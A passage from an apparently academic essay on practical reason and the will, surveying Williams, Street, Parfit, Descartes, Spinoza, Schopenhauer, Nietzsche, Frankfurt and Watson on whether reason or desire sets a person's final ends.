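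That defence applies only to standards that are really part of agency. If a person can't weigh reasons without caring about consistency and about taking the means to her ends, the shmagent can't reasonably ask to do without those standards. But if she can weigh reasons without caring about other people, as the Mafioso seems to do, being unable to escape agency won't lead her to care about them. Enoch himself believes in objective reasons and denies only that we can derive them from the nature of action, so his objection doesn't by itself imply that perfect reasoners will have different values.

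### Williams on sound deliberation

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that what a person has reason to do depends on her existing motivations. According to Phan (2008), in *Are There Internal Reasons?*, Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a sound deliberative route to doing it from her *subjective motivational set*. Besides cravings, this set includes her loyalties, projects, emotional patterns and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. A reason that meets this condition is *internal*, and one that did not depend on it would be *external*.

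Sound deliberation corrects false beliefs. In Williams's example, a man wants a drink of gin and thinks the bottle beside him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He has no reason to drink from it, however much he wants to. Sound deliberation also includes finding means, deciding how to fit several projects together, and working out what would satisfy a vague aim. A nurse who wants a worthwhile career may conclude that for her this means caring for dying patients. Imagination is also part of deliberation, since vividly picturing the work may lead her to want it or stop wanting it. For Williams, then, reasoning can give people new final ends as well as means, but only ends that they can reach from what they already care about.

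Williams illustrated the limit with the story of Owen Wingrave, whose father insists that he has a reason to join the army because their family has always done so. Owen hates everything about military life. If no amount of sound deliberation would bring him to want to join, Williams would say that the father's statement is false. An external reason would have to be able to explain Owen's action, so correct deliberation would have to be able to lead him to believe in the reason and be motivated by that belief. But none of his existing motivations gives him a starting point for that deliberation.

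Phan replies that we have no good grounds for denying that a rational person's desires could respond directly to his beliefs about reasons. He also describes a man who wants to stay dry and knows that he must get under shelter, but isn't motivated to move. The man seems to be ignoring a reason. Phan argues that the man's desire to stay dry can't explain why by itself, and that we also need a requirement to take the means to one's ends. Williams could treat that requirement as part of sound deliberation. But if one requirement of reason holds for people whether or not they care about it, Kantians can ask why others shouldn't too.

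Korsgaard made a closely related point in the 1980s, arguing that if pure practical reason can motivate a rational person, then sound reasoning leads to morality whatever motives that person starts with, and moral reasons satisfy Williams's condition. Williams later accepted that Kant's position could count as a limiting case of his own. Baize (2012), in *Bernard Williams's Internalism*, goes further and argues that Williams presupposed no particular theory of practical reason. On this reading, Williams was discussing only the reasons a person *has*, meaning those he is capable of acting on. The view from the top of the Sears Tower may be a reason to go up, but a man too afraid of heights to go up doesn't have that reason. Baize acknowledges that many readers will think this makes Williams's thesis trivial.

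So the condition alone can't establish that perfect reasoners will differ. They will differ if sound deliberation contains only the methods Williams listed, because two people could use them all correctly and still reach different conclusions if their loyalties and projects differed. Williams thought this was our situation, and that Kant had not shown that anything in deliberation itself leads everyone to morality.

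### The ideally coherent Caligula

The American philosopher Sharon Street thinks that a person's existing values, together with the facts, determine what she has reason to do. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) applies this view to the philosopher Allan Gibbard's *ideally coherent Caligula*, who aims only at maximising other people's suffering. He has no false beliefs about his victims, he takes effective means, and none of his values conflict. Street accepts that this Caligula has most reason to torture people, a result that many people would take as a refutation of her view.

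Street thinks other people's values still give them excellent reasons to stop him and lock him up. She also thinks such a character would be very unlike any actual human being. The historical Caligula presumably wanted companionship and feared pain, and may have had attachments that his cruelty damaged, so he could have been mistaken by his own standards. Most of our confidence that cruel people are making a mistake may come from cases like his.

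A Kantian would deny that the ideally coherent Caligula is fully coherent, because Caligula values his own ability to set ends but gives no weight to the same ability in his victims. This is a contradiction only if his reason for valuing his own agency is also a reason to value theirs, a premise that Kant first introduced as a postulate and Korsgaard tried to defend. Without that premise, it follows, as Street holds, that two agents can reason perfectly, know all the same facts, and permanently disagree about whether suffering is worth preventing.

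### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Caligula is a difficult test because moral horror may affect how people judge his rationality. Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) avoids this problem because it involves only one man. He cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. On Monday, he would choose agony on Tuesday over a slightly painful operation on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his and that it will hurt just as much as on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He has no theory about Tuesdays, such as a belief that a god rewards people who suffer on them.

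On Hume's account, nothing is wrong with this preference, because it involves no false belief and no mistake about means. Parfit thinks it is plainly irrational, because the man prefers the worse of two pains, and the fact that it falls on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

Parfit thinks that a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has mistaken preferences, even if he manages them perfectly. Showing that the man is inconsistent wouldn't establish this. On Monday he might pay to move his operation to Tuesday, on Tuesday morning pay to put it off until Wednesday, and on Wednesday pay to move it to the following Tuesday. If he is careless, he could go on paying every week and never have the operation. But if he foresees this, he can arrange on Monday that he won't be able to cancel. People who plan to start a diet tomorrow and change their minds each morning have the same problem,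 and we wouldn't conclude from this that they are wrong about what is worth wanting.

Street defends the man by asking people to imagine him in more detail. If he also has ordinary human attitudes, he probably values his life as a whole, makes plans that include Tuesdays, and regrets past pain he could have avoided. His indifference would then conflict with other things he cares about, and Street can agree that he is making a mistake. If we remove every such attitude, we are imagining a very alien creature rather than an ordinary man with one odd gap. Street thinks this creature seems strange rather than irrational. We should expect to find him strange, because natural selection would not have favoured ancestors who did not try to avoid being hurt on Tuesdays.

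Street's explanation accounts for why almost everyone cares about future pain, but it doesn't show that caring is rationally optional. Evolution may also explain why people can count, but that wouldn't show that arithmetic depends on our attitudes. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit turned the case into a general argument. He claimed that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony. Theories that base all reasons on a person's present desires imply that someone who lacks the relevant desire has no such reason, so he concluded that these theories are false. Street would reject the first premise, which Parfit defends mainly by saying that its denial is very hard to believe.

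The man does mind the pain once Tuesday arrives, so both sides can agree that he has a reason to avoid it on that day. They disagree about whether Tuesday's pain also gives him a reason on Monday. Parfit thinks it does, and therefore that two perfectly rational people would both want to avoid agony on every day of the week, whatever else they wanted. Street thinks it does so only if something the man cares about on Monday connects him to that pain, so one perfect reasoner could book the operation for Tuesday and another for Wednesday.

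## Is the intellect itself a tool of a deeper striving?

Hume thought reason serves the passions but still has some work of its own, such as finding out whether the city hospital offers the training the nurse wants. Other philosophers have argued that willing, or a striving more basic than any choice, is already present when a person answers a plain question of fact. René Descartes held a version of this view without meaning to demote the intellect, but two centuries later Arthur Schopenhauer concluded that the intellect is a tool of the will.

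### Descartes on judging as an act of will

In the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes asks how he can make mistakes if his power of judgement comes from a God who would not deceive him. He answers that judging takes two powers. The understanding only presents ideas, and the will affirms or denies them. Suppose the nurse reads that the new ward is fully staffed, when it is in fact six nurses short. She makes a mistake only if she affirms that idea, not if she merely has it in mind.

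Descartes describes the will as a single, indivisible ability to affirm or deny, and to pursue or avoid. He finds his understanding limited, because he can easily conceive of a greater one, but he cannot conceive of a greater will. People can therefore affirm things they don't clearly understand, and Descartes thinks all error comes from doing so. His remedy is to resolve firmly not to judge until the truth is clear.

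Descartes holds that nobody believes anything without an act of will, which makes the will basic to thought. But he thinks knowledge ought always to come before the will's decision. When he asked whether he existed, he could not help judging that he did, because great clarity in his understanding produced a strong inclination in his will. He thinks such a judgement is freer than one made with indifference. He therefore agrees with Scotus that clear evidence settles what a person believes, but counts the resulting belief as a free act.

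### Spinoza's reply

Baruch Spinoza denied in his *Ethics* (1677) that the mind has a faculty of will. He held that it has only particular acts of affirming and denying, and that "the will" is a general term for what these acts have in common, as "stoniness" is for what stones have in common. He said the same of "the intellect".

In Proposition 49 of Part II, Spinoza argues that acts of will are nothing more than ideas. His example is the affirmation that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. Nobody can affirm this without the idea of a triangle, and he says that the idea of a triangle must in turn involve this affirmation. Since neither can exist without the other, they are the same thing. Because he picked the example at random, he takes the result to hold for every idea and concludes that will and intellect are the same.

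Spinoza's claim that the idea of a triangle must involve affirming that its angles equal two right angles is doubtful as it stands, because a child can have the idea without knowing the theorem. Spinoza presumably means a complete idea of a triangle, from which the theorem follows. But then the triangle isn't a random example, and other ideas may not involve an affirmation in the same way. A nurse's idea of a fully staffed ward, for instance, doesn't seem to include the claim that such a ward exists.

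Spinoza has a better argument for cases like the nurse's. He imagines a boy who pictures a horse and thinks of nothing else. The boy will take the horse to be there, because he has no other idea that excludes it. Adults can picture a winged horse without believing in it only because they have other ideas that rule it out. If this is right, the nurse takes the sentence about staffing as true as soon as she understands it, without a separate decision to assent, and doubts it when she remembers what the last advertisement left out. Spinoza concludes that to suspend judgement is to perceive that one doesn't grasp the matter adequately. He points out that dreamers can't suspend judgement at will about what they dream.

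This explains belief and doubt without a separate act of assent. Descartes could reply that the nurse may still choose whether to look for evidence about staffing. Spinoza would trace that choice to other ideas, and those to earlier causes without end, because he thinks every act of the mind has a determining cause.

### Striving as the essence of each thing

So far, "will" has meant only affirming and denying, and Spinoza warns readers not to confuse it with desire. He turns to desire in Part III, where he argues that nothing contains anything that could destroy it, so only an outside cause can. He infers in Proposition 6 that each thing, as far as it can by its own power, strives to persist in its being. In Proposition 7, he identifies this striving, which scholars call by its Latin name *conatus*, with the thing's actual essence.

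In a note to Proposition 9, Spinoza calls the striving "will" when he considers the mind alone, and "appetite" when he considers mind and body together. Desire is appetite that a person is conscious of. He then reverses the intellectualists' explanation, arguing that people judge something good because they strive for it.

The derivation has a gap, because a stone may contain nothing that would destroy it and still not be trying to last. Spinoza fills the gap with his doctrine that every finite thing expresses the power of God, which few readers now accept. A burning candle is also hard to explain, because it seems to use itself up. Human beings plainly try to stay alive, but that is an observation about living things. People also sometimes give up their lives for something they think matters more, and Spinoza has to say that outside causes have overpowered them.

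Spinoza's claim about goodness could be true even if the derivation fails. The nurse may call the training good because she already wants to be better at her work. An intellectualist will object that when she first learned what the training involved, she seems to have judged it good before she wanted it. Spinoza can answer that she connected it with something she was already striving for, so this example, like the pension, leaves the dispute unresolved.

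Spinoza, however, says that the mind is active insofar as it has adequate ideas and passive insofar as its ideas are confused. A person who understands something is therefore exercising her striving, and her intellect is not a tool that supplies information to a separate power.

### What Schopenhauer meant by "will"

Schopenhauer published his main work in December 1818 and added a second volume in 1844, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Schopenhauer*. Chapter 19 of the second volume, "On the Primacy of the Will in Self-Consciousness", gives twelve arguments for ranking the will above the intellect. In the 1909 English edition, *The World as Will and Idea*, he introduces them by saying that every philosopher before him had located the core of a human being in knowing. This claim ignores Henry of Ghent, Scotus and Hume.

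Schopenhauer uses "will" broadly, to cover hoping, fearing, loving and hating as well as deciding. Günter Zöller, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Schopenhauer* (Janaway, 1999), describes it as a term for a person's whole affective and volitional side. Much of what Schopenhauer shows about the "will" is therefore about what this discussion has called desires and drives. He also doesn't believe in the voluntarists' free power of choice, since he thinks a person's unchanging character and the motives before her make her choice necessary.

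The chapter is also part of a theory about all of reality. Kant had argued that people can know things only as they appear, never as they are in themselves. Schopenhauer replied that everyone knows one thing, their own body, from the inside. The nurse can see her arm rise, like anyone else, but she also experiences raising it. He concluded that what she experiences as will is the inner nature of her body, and by extension of everything else, including falling stones. On this view, will and body are two aspects of one reality, so the will doesn't cause the body's movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their relation to that between electricity and a spark.

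Schopenhauer admits that even inner experience doesn't reveal the will completely, since people know it only through successive acts in time. But extending the will from human beings to stones needs much more support than that experience can give. A reader can reject this extension and still accept that fear distorts judgement, so the psychological arguments deserve separate treatment, although some of them rely on the metaphysics.

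### Six of Schopenhauer's arguments

**Schopenhauer infers that the will is the intellect's master because it can stop a train of thought.** He grants that thoughts also move the will, which seems to favour the intellect. Someone sitting alone thinks of a danger and grows anxious, then imagines a happy outcome and cheers up, then remembers an old insult and gets angry. As Schopenhauer puts it, "the intellect plays, and the will must dance to it." But she can also refuse to think about the insult, if her will is in earnest.

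Henry of Ghent had said much the same when he argued that the will can order reason to stop considering something. Schopenhauer's account of the case weakens the inference, because the person shuts out the memory knowing that it will upset her to no purpose, and he says that the will decides "in conformity with this abstract knowledge". Her judgement about which thoughts will hurt her therefore helps control her. His favourite image, a strong blind man carrying a lame man who can see, fits the case well, but it doesn't establish which man chooses where they go.

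Schopenhauer argues that wishes are not products of knowledge, because people sometimes discover what they want only from their reactions to events. A man is unsure whether to carry out a plan, which may be impossible anyway. When he hears that it is feasible, he is overjoyed, and only then realises how much he wanted it. Another man signs a contract he believes he wants, but feels relieved when the other side breaks it.

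This is good evidence against the view that all desires come from conscious judgements. But beliefs can be hidden too. The nurse may not realise that she has been assuming her sister will look after their mother until her sister says she is moving abroad. The examples show that people don't know their own beliefs or desires very well.

**Hard thinking exhausts people, while wanting requires no rest, effort or practice.** People have to suspend thinking in sleep for nearly a third of their lives. A newborn screams with desire before it knows what it desires, and adults get angry before they have understood what happened. Schopenhauer infers that the will is a person's essence, and that thinking is work the will imposes on the brain.

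Schopenhauer's contrast between an intellect that tires and a will that doesn't depends on comparing the most laborious thinking with the most spontaneous wanting. Seeing a table in the room takes no effort, while sticking to a decision through a bad winter does. People also stop wanting things, such as food after a large meal. Schopenhauer answers that the will never pauses, since it keeps the heart beating during sleep. But a heartbeat counts as willing only if the body is the will in visible form, so he has to rely on his metaphysics to defend the argument against experience.

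**Emotion both interferes with thinking and improves it.** Fear stops people from noticing an escape route beside them. Someone who has adopted a hypothesis sees everything that confirms it and nothing that doesn't. Schopenhauer claims that people adding up their accounts make more mistakes in their own favour than against themselves, without intending to cheat. He says the intellect never disturbs the will in the same way, except in the rare genius whose thinking weakens his capacity for action. He takes this difference as a sign that the will is original.

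He makes the relation one-sided partly by how he assigns blame. If the nurse's hopes lead her to a false belief about the ward, he says the will has disturbed the intellect. If a false belief leads her to want the wrong job, he says the intellect has made a mistake in its own domain. A neutral description would be that each has misled the other.

He also argues that need can sharpen the intellect. A dull man becomes shrewd when his own interests are at stake, a miser never forgets a loss, and a horse stops at an inn where someone fed it years ago. He compares the will in these cases to a rider spurring a horse. These effects are real, but if dulled thinking and sharpened thinking both count as evidence that the will comes first, it is hard to say what would count against that claim. Both effects show that what people want affects how well they think. What they think could also affect what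 they want, as in his own example of the person sitting alone.

**A strong will can accompany a weak understanding.** Schopenhauer argues that if willing resulted from knowing, people with more will would have more understanding, since a result can't contain what was not in its source. But some very stubborn people understand very little, and many animals want things violently. Anger, too, is often far out of proportion to its cause, even when the angry person isn't mistaken about what happened.

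The part about anger assumes that a cause must be as large as its effect. But a small remark can set off a great rage, as a spark can set off an explosion, and the man's judgement that someone has insulted him may still direct his rage at that person. The point about animals and infants is stronger, because it shows that wanting can exist without reasoning. Aquinas would have agreed, since he attributed a sensory appetite to animals and reserved the word "will" for an appetite guided by intellect. So the argument shows that human beings share a kind of motivation with animals, but leaves open whether reasoning can give them another kind.

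**People blame a bad will more than a weak intellect.** When someone does wrong, his friends call him thoughtless or confused rather than wicked. People see a great difference between a judge who made an error and one who took a bribe. They excuse a stupid man because he can't help it, but would laugh at the same excuse for a bad man, though Schopenhauer thinks both conditions are innate. He concludes that people regard the will as the person and the intellect as the person's tool.

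The observation about excuses is largely right, although people do blame a nurse who gives the wrong dose because she didn't check the chart. Schopenhauer could say they blame her for not caring enough to check. But the way people blame each other shows what they hold each other responsible for, which may not be what produces their ends. Aristotle drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence, since he thought people regard what they do from reason as most fully their own.

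The six support only a claim about influence, that desires direct attention, bias conclusions and supply the energy for thinking, often without the person noticing. To show that the intellect is *only* a tool, Schopenhauer would have to show that its results never change what a person fundamentally wants. He does assert that all teaching alters a person's knowledge and never the basic direction of her will, and he compares believing otherwise to believing that a man's lantern makes him walk. If someone changes after learning something, he says she has a better view of how to get what she always wanted. Humeans explained the pension case the same way, and his explanation needs the same independent evidence that the desire was there earlier.

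### Nietzsche on drives without a single will

Friedrich Nietzsche, who was greatly influenced by Schopenhauer, kept the idea that conscious reasoning is a late and dependent part of the mind, but rejected the idea of a single will underneath it. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he complains that Schopenhauer adopted a popular prejudice by treating the will as the thing everyone knows best. Nietzsche says that willing is complicated and is a single thing only in name. It includes sensations, a thought that gives a command, and a feeling of superiority over whatever has to obey. The person who wills both commands and obeys, but identifies with the part that commands.

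*Daybreak* (1881) applies the idea to self-control. Nietzsche lists six ways to fight a violent drive, including avoiding every opportunity to satisfy it, indulging it until it becomes disgusting, and tying it to a painful thought. He then says that a person doesn't control whether she wants to fight the drive or which method she tries, and that her intellect is only the instrument of a rival drive. On this view, when the nurse complains on the train about how strong her homesickness is, one drive is really complaining about another.

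The view that there are two drives handles Schopenhauer's case of the forbidden thought better than his own view does, because no single thing has to oppose itself. Schopenhauer had to say that one will is both attracted to a memory and repelled by it.

In *The Gay Science* (1882), Nietzsche argues that reasoning is only a certain way in which the drives behave towards each other. He is responding to Spinoza's advice to understand human actions instead of laughing at them, lamenting them or cursing them. Nietzsche replies that understanding results when the impulses to laugh, lament and curse have each put forward a one-sided view and reached a settlement. He thinks people are conscious only of the settlement, so they mistake understanding for something opposed to the impulses.

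On this picture, a person's final ends depend on which drives win, and what we call reasoning is part of that contest. But Nietzsche describes drives as complaining, commanding and holding views. If he means this literally, each drive is a small agent with its own judgements and desires, and we can ask whether its intellect or its will comes first. We can avoid this problem by reading the language as shorthand. A drive might simply dispose someone to see her situation in a certain way, as when a hungry person notices bakeries or an ambitious one notices job vacancies.

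That reading gives the intellect a larger role than Nietzsche seems to want. Even if thinking is a relation among drives, that relation may respond to evidence. Similarly, committee members may each look only for evidence that suits their own department and still arrive at an accurate budget by arguing with each other.

### If the intellect is a tool, how can knowledge quiet the will?

Schopenhauer himself describes cases in which the intellect stops serving the will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Schopenhauer*, he thought the intellect exists to keep an organism alive, but that a few people have far more of it than this requires. Such a person, whom he calls a genius, can contemplate an object without wanting anything from it and make a work of art out of what he sees. In the last part of his system, a person who understands that life consists of endless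 striving and suffering may give up willing altogether, which a mere tool of the will could not bring about.

One reply is that the intellect can do more than it developed to do. A knife made for the kitchen can also carve figures, and an organ that developed for finding food may turn out to be capable of geometry. This explains how disinterested thought is possible, but it gives up the claim that the intellect is a mere tool, because the intellect now counts as a tool only by its origin and not by what it does.

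Zöller reports another reply, which keeps the will in control throughout. He explains that, on Schopenhauer's view, the will itself turns the self away from willing, and so negates itself. The intellect provides a picture of what life is like, and the will gives up. But it is unclear why it would. Schopenhauer says that knowledge moves people only by showing them how to get what they already want, and what they want most basically is to live. If a picture of life can end that want, then knowledge has changed the basic direction of a will, which he said was impossible. It is hard to see how he can hold both that the ascetic gives up willing and that the intellect only guides the will toward what it already wants.

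### Does the argument undermine itself?

If reasoning only ever serves drives, a person's conclusions will be the ones that suit her drives, whether or not they are true. The argument for this view is itself reasoning, so if the view is correct, the argument gives nobody grounds to believe it. Zöller notes a version of this problem in Schopenhauer, because if human cognition developed for practical, biological tasks, it is badly equipped for theory, including philosophy.

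Schopenhauer unintentionally illustrates how personal interest can bias reasoning. He accuses scholars who reject new truths of acting like bribed judges, and cites the physicists who still denied Goethe's theory of colours. But the physicists were right to prefer Newton's account, and Schopenhauer, who had worked on colour with Goethe, overlooked his own stake in the matter.

A defender can say that conclusions that serve drives need not be unreliable, because serving a drive often requires the truth. A thirsty animal that is wrong about where the water is will die. This argument is convincing for practical beliefs like that one, but much less so for theories about the inner nature of the world, because a person can be wrong about those all her life and come to no harm.

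Schopenhauer has a different answer to the charge that such theories undermine themselves. He says the intellect by its own nature "aims at the truth" and works perfectly when the will is silent. His own philosophy could then be the product of a mind in that state. But this answer depends on an intellect that has stopped serving the will, so he can meet the charge only by conceding that the intellect is more than a tool.

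Nietzsche is more willing to accept the consequence. He calls every great philosophy an involuntary memoir of its author, and when he imagines readers objecting that his own view is also only an interpretation, he answers "so much the better". A belief's origin also does not settle whether it is true, since a scholar may set out from pure envy to prove a rival wrong and succeed. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche suggests that people come closer to objectivity by looking at a thing through many different feelings, which would let one person's bias expose another's.

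The exposure works only if the scholars can sometimes recognise a good argument that none of them wanted to hear. Envy may lead someone to look for a flaw in a proof, but if he finds a real one, he does so because the proof is flawed. A defender of drives can accept this and keep most of their view about ends. The nurse's drives might determine which questions she asks, and the evidence might determine the answers, but she might still call the training good only because she was already striving for it.

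## Is a person to be identified with reason or with the will?

Nietzsche thought that a person who fights one of her drives identifies with the part of her that gives the orders. The nurse did something like this on the train when she sided with her ambition against her homesickness. Both desires were literally hers, so we need to explain why one of them seems more truly hers. Harry Frankfurt answered that a person makes a desire her own by wanting it to move her to act. Gary Watson replied that a person's own point of view is her judgement about what is worth doing.

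### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt set out his theory in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Watson (1982) reprinted it in *Free Will* alongside his own reply. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as go home. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to act on the craving, and may take precautions so that he can't. A person has a *second-order volition* if she also wants a particular desire to move her to act. The nurse has one if she wants her ambition, rather than her homesickness, to decide whether she stays on the train.

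Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. This is close to Hobbes's last appetite and much narrower than the medieval power of choice. A man can firmly intend to give up smoking while his will, in Frankfurt's sense, is to smoke.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The *unwilling addict* also wants to stay off the drug, and wants to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The *willing addict* is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But Frankfurt thinks he takes it freely and may be morally responsible for doing so, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to. The *wanton addict* has no second-order volitions.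 He may want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

Frankfurt counts as wantons all nonhuman animals that have desires, all very young children, and perhaps some adults. A wanton need not be stupid or impulsive. The wanton addict might compare prices, plan how to avoid the police and put off a dose until it is safe, all without asking whether he wants this craving to move him. Frankfurt uses the rational wanton to support his claim that "the essence of being a person lies not in reason but in will". He adds that a creature without reason could not be a person, because only a rational creature can become critically aware of its own will and form second-order volitions.

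This qualification makes both powers essential in the sense that a person can't lack either. The rational wanton shows only that skill in finding means is not enough to make someone a person. An intellectualist can agree, because he thinks the intellect also judges ends, and the wanton never judges whether his craving is worth satisfying.

Suppose the wanton addict's considered opinion is that his addiction is ruining his life, but he has no wish for another desire to override his craving. Frankfurt would still call him a wanton. He says in a note that second-order volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously. An intellectualist would have to say either that this addict is already a person or that he doesn't really hold that opinion.

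### Watson's reply

In "Free Agency" (1975), Watson objects that second-order volitions are only more desires. The unwilling addict's craving conflicts with his desire to abstain, and a further desire about those two just adds another desire to the conflict. He might not care whether this further desire wins, which would make him a wanton about his second-order volitions. The same problem would arise for a third-order desire, and so on without end.

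Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and answered that a person can stop it without being arbitrary by identifying *decisively* with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no question remains about whether she wants to want what she wants. Watson replies that if being decisive only means refusing to go any higher, it is arbitrary after all. If it means more than that, the commitment itself stops the regress, and a person could commit herself directly to a course of action without having any higher-order desires. He also points out that people deciding what to do don't usually begin by asking which of their desires to act on; the nurse, for example, spent her two weeks comparing jobs.

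Watson's own account draws on Plato. For Hume, reason only works out how to get what a person already wants. For Plato, as Watson reads him, reason also determines how much each outcome is worth, and to think something good is already to want it. Appetite, emotion and upbringing produce other wants independently of this judgement, so a person can want something without valuing it.

In Watson's examples, a woman has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither places any value on the action, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person does value what she wants but wants it more strongly than she values it. Wants that come from a person's values differ from other wants in their source, and both kinds can have the same object. Someone may want to eat because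 she is hungry or because she judges that she needs the nourishment. A strict upbringing can also leave a man with an aversion to divorce long after he has stopped seeing any justification for staying married.

A person's *valuational system* consists roughly of the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, say make up a good and defensible life. Together with her factual beliefs, it produces her judgements about what to do. Her *motivational system* is whatever actually moves her to act. She acts freely to the extent that her values determine what she does. The kleptomaniac is unfree because his desire to steal operates independently of his values.

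This account also seems to stop the regress. A person can reject one of her values only by relying on others, so if she stepped back from all of them at once, she would have no standpoint from which to judge them. But the way she acquired the whole set might still make us doubt that it is hers. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson raised this problem for Frankfurt, asking whether the conditioned citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have exactly the desires they want to have. He conceded in a footnote that the point applies equally to his own essay. A conditioned citizen could calmly judge that her life is good and act on that judgment, and by the 1975 account she would be a free agent.

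Frankfurt was less troubled by such cases. He thought that if someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both might be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compared them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment, and who are each fully responsible for turning it on. This may be right about responsibility, but it doesn't explain why a desire that someone else planted should count as part of who the addict is.

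Another difficulty for Watson's account is that people can be fully committed to something they judge less than best. The nurse might start a love affair she considers unwise, enjoy it without regret, and never feel that a desire has overpowered her. If Watson replies that she values the affair more than she admits, he can no longer identify her values with the ones she would state in a cool and honest moment, and he needs some other way to tell what they are.

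### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt developed his answer over the following decades. In his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2004) holds that to identify with a motive is to accept it. People accept most of their motives without noticing, and sometimes only in weary resignation. They reject a few as alien. Frankfurt imagines a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. He argues that this desire gives the father no reason at all to kill him, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh.

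A person is *wholehearted* when she is fully resolved about which of her motives she stands behind, even if she still feels a contrary pull. Wholeheartedness requires only that she has no reservations at any higher level, so she doesn't need an endless series of further desires.

But a wanton has no reservations either. Frankfurt can reply that the wanton never considers his motives, whereas a person considers hers and finds nothing in them to resist. This separates the two, but an intellectualist will say that finding nothing to resist is a judgement. Frankfurt's best response is that a person can accept a motive without thinking about it, as some people do when they act on a desire to be kind without deliberating. He then has to explain how unthinking acceptance differs from simply having a desire.

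J. David Velleman doubts that wholeheartedness is even desirable. In *Self to Self* (2020), he discusses Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who loved his father but also violently hated him, and who insisted that his hostile thoughts were foreign to him. Velleman argues that trying to disown his hatred made the Rat Man ill, and that he should have accepted his ambivalence. Frankfurt recommends consciously rejecting an unwelcome motive rather than hiding it from oneself, but Velleman doubts that this would have been much healthier. One case, as Freud interpreted it, is weak evidence about what is good for people in general, but it does make it harder to assume that a motive stops being someone's own when he disowns it.

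### Love and the unthinkable

In the lectures, Frankfurt distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. A person may want to flick away a crumb and be willing to do so, but she would not mind if the desire vanished. When she cares about something, she wants to keep wanting it, and will try to revive the desire if it fades.

Love is a kind of caring. A person who loves something cares about it for its own sake, would not accept a substitute, and can't start or stop loving it just by deciding to. Frankfurt calls love *volitional* because it essentially consists in being disposed to act for the good of what one loves, and to count that good as a reason, whatever one feels or believes about it. Parents' love for their children makes the children seem valuable to them, and doesn't usually come from noticing that the children are exceptionally valuable. On this view, the nurse needs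 no reason to love her mother, but loving her gives the nurse reasons to visit. Frankfurt concludes that love supplies people's final ends, and that the ultimate authority over what they should do lies "not in reason but in the will".

His main argument for this conclusion concerns what it is for something to be important:

1. Something is important only if it makes an important difference.
2. To know whether it is important, we must therefore already know whether the difference it makes is important.
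3. This leads to an endless regress unless something other than a judgement of importance stops it.
4. Only facts about what people care about can stop it.
5. Therefore, nothing is important apart from what people care about.

Someone like Parfit would deny that the first premise holds in general. He would say that agony matters in itself, not because of some further difference it makes. The regress shows that explanations of importance have to stop somewhere, but not that they must stop at what someone cares about.

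Frankfurt agrees with Hume that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger involves no mistake in logic. But he thinks anyone with that preference would be *volitionally irrational*, because they would be prepared to make a choice that other people could not bring themselves to make in any circumstances. Even having to deliberate about it would show that something was wrong with them. For a normal person the choice is *unthinkable*, meaning that she has the power and skill to carry it out but can't bring herself to do it.

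Less extreme actions can also be unthinkable for a particular person. The nurse might conclude that she ought to put her mother in a care home and then find that she can't sign the form. Frankfurt would say that this inability helps define who she is. An intellectualist could answer that she was never really convinced, or that she was convinced and lost her nerve.

Some volitional limits are common to nearly everyone. Frankfurt thinks people can't help caring about staying alive, having some contact with others, and avoiding crippling injury, chronic suffering and endless boredom. He says that someone who loved suffering for its own sake would have made no error, though his will would be deformed. So Frankfurt, like Street, would not accuse the ideally coherent Caligula of a mistake. He does say that all fully rational people share some final ends, but because he counts having a recognisably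 human will as part of being rational, not because reasoning leads people to those ends.

Frankfurt's view is very different from what the voluntarists meant by putting the will first. Scotus thought the will is free because it can choose either of two opposites, whereas Frankfurt thinks a person's nature lies in what she cannot help willing. Frankfurt presumes that natural selection made people love being alive. In the terms used here, much of what he calls the will therefore consists of desires and drives that a person accepts.

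Frankfurt denies that such a will is a form of compulsion. An addict submits to his craving unwillingly, whereas a lover wholeheartedly endorses her love and can't help endorsing it. But the willing addict is wholehearted too, and he protects his craving from fading. If he cares about the drugged state for its own sake, Frankfurt seems committed to saying that he loves it and that this love helps define who he is. Watson could ask whether the addict thinks such a life is worth living. Frankfurt would reply that people can recognise many things as valuable without caring about them, so what the addict thinks of his life's value doesn't settle what he is committed to.

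### A desire to follow reasons

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman looked for an answer between reason and the will. On the standard account of action, a desire and a belief cause a person's body to move. *Agency and Alienation* quotes his complaint that this account leaves the problem of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". Nagel's man with the coin and the pencil sharpener fits the account, but he doesn't seem to be in charge of what he does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, a growing family of theories starts from this contrast between full-fledged action and "mere activity".

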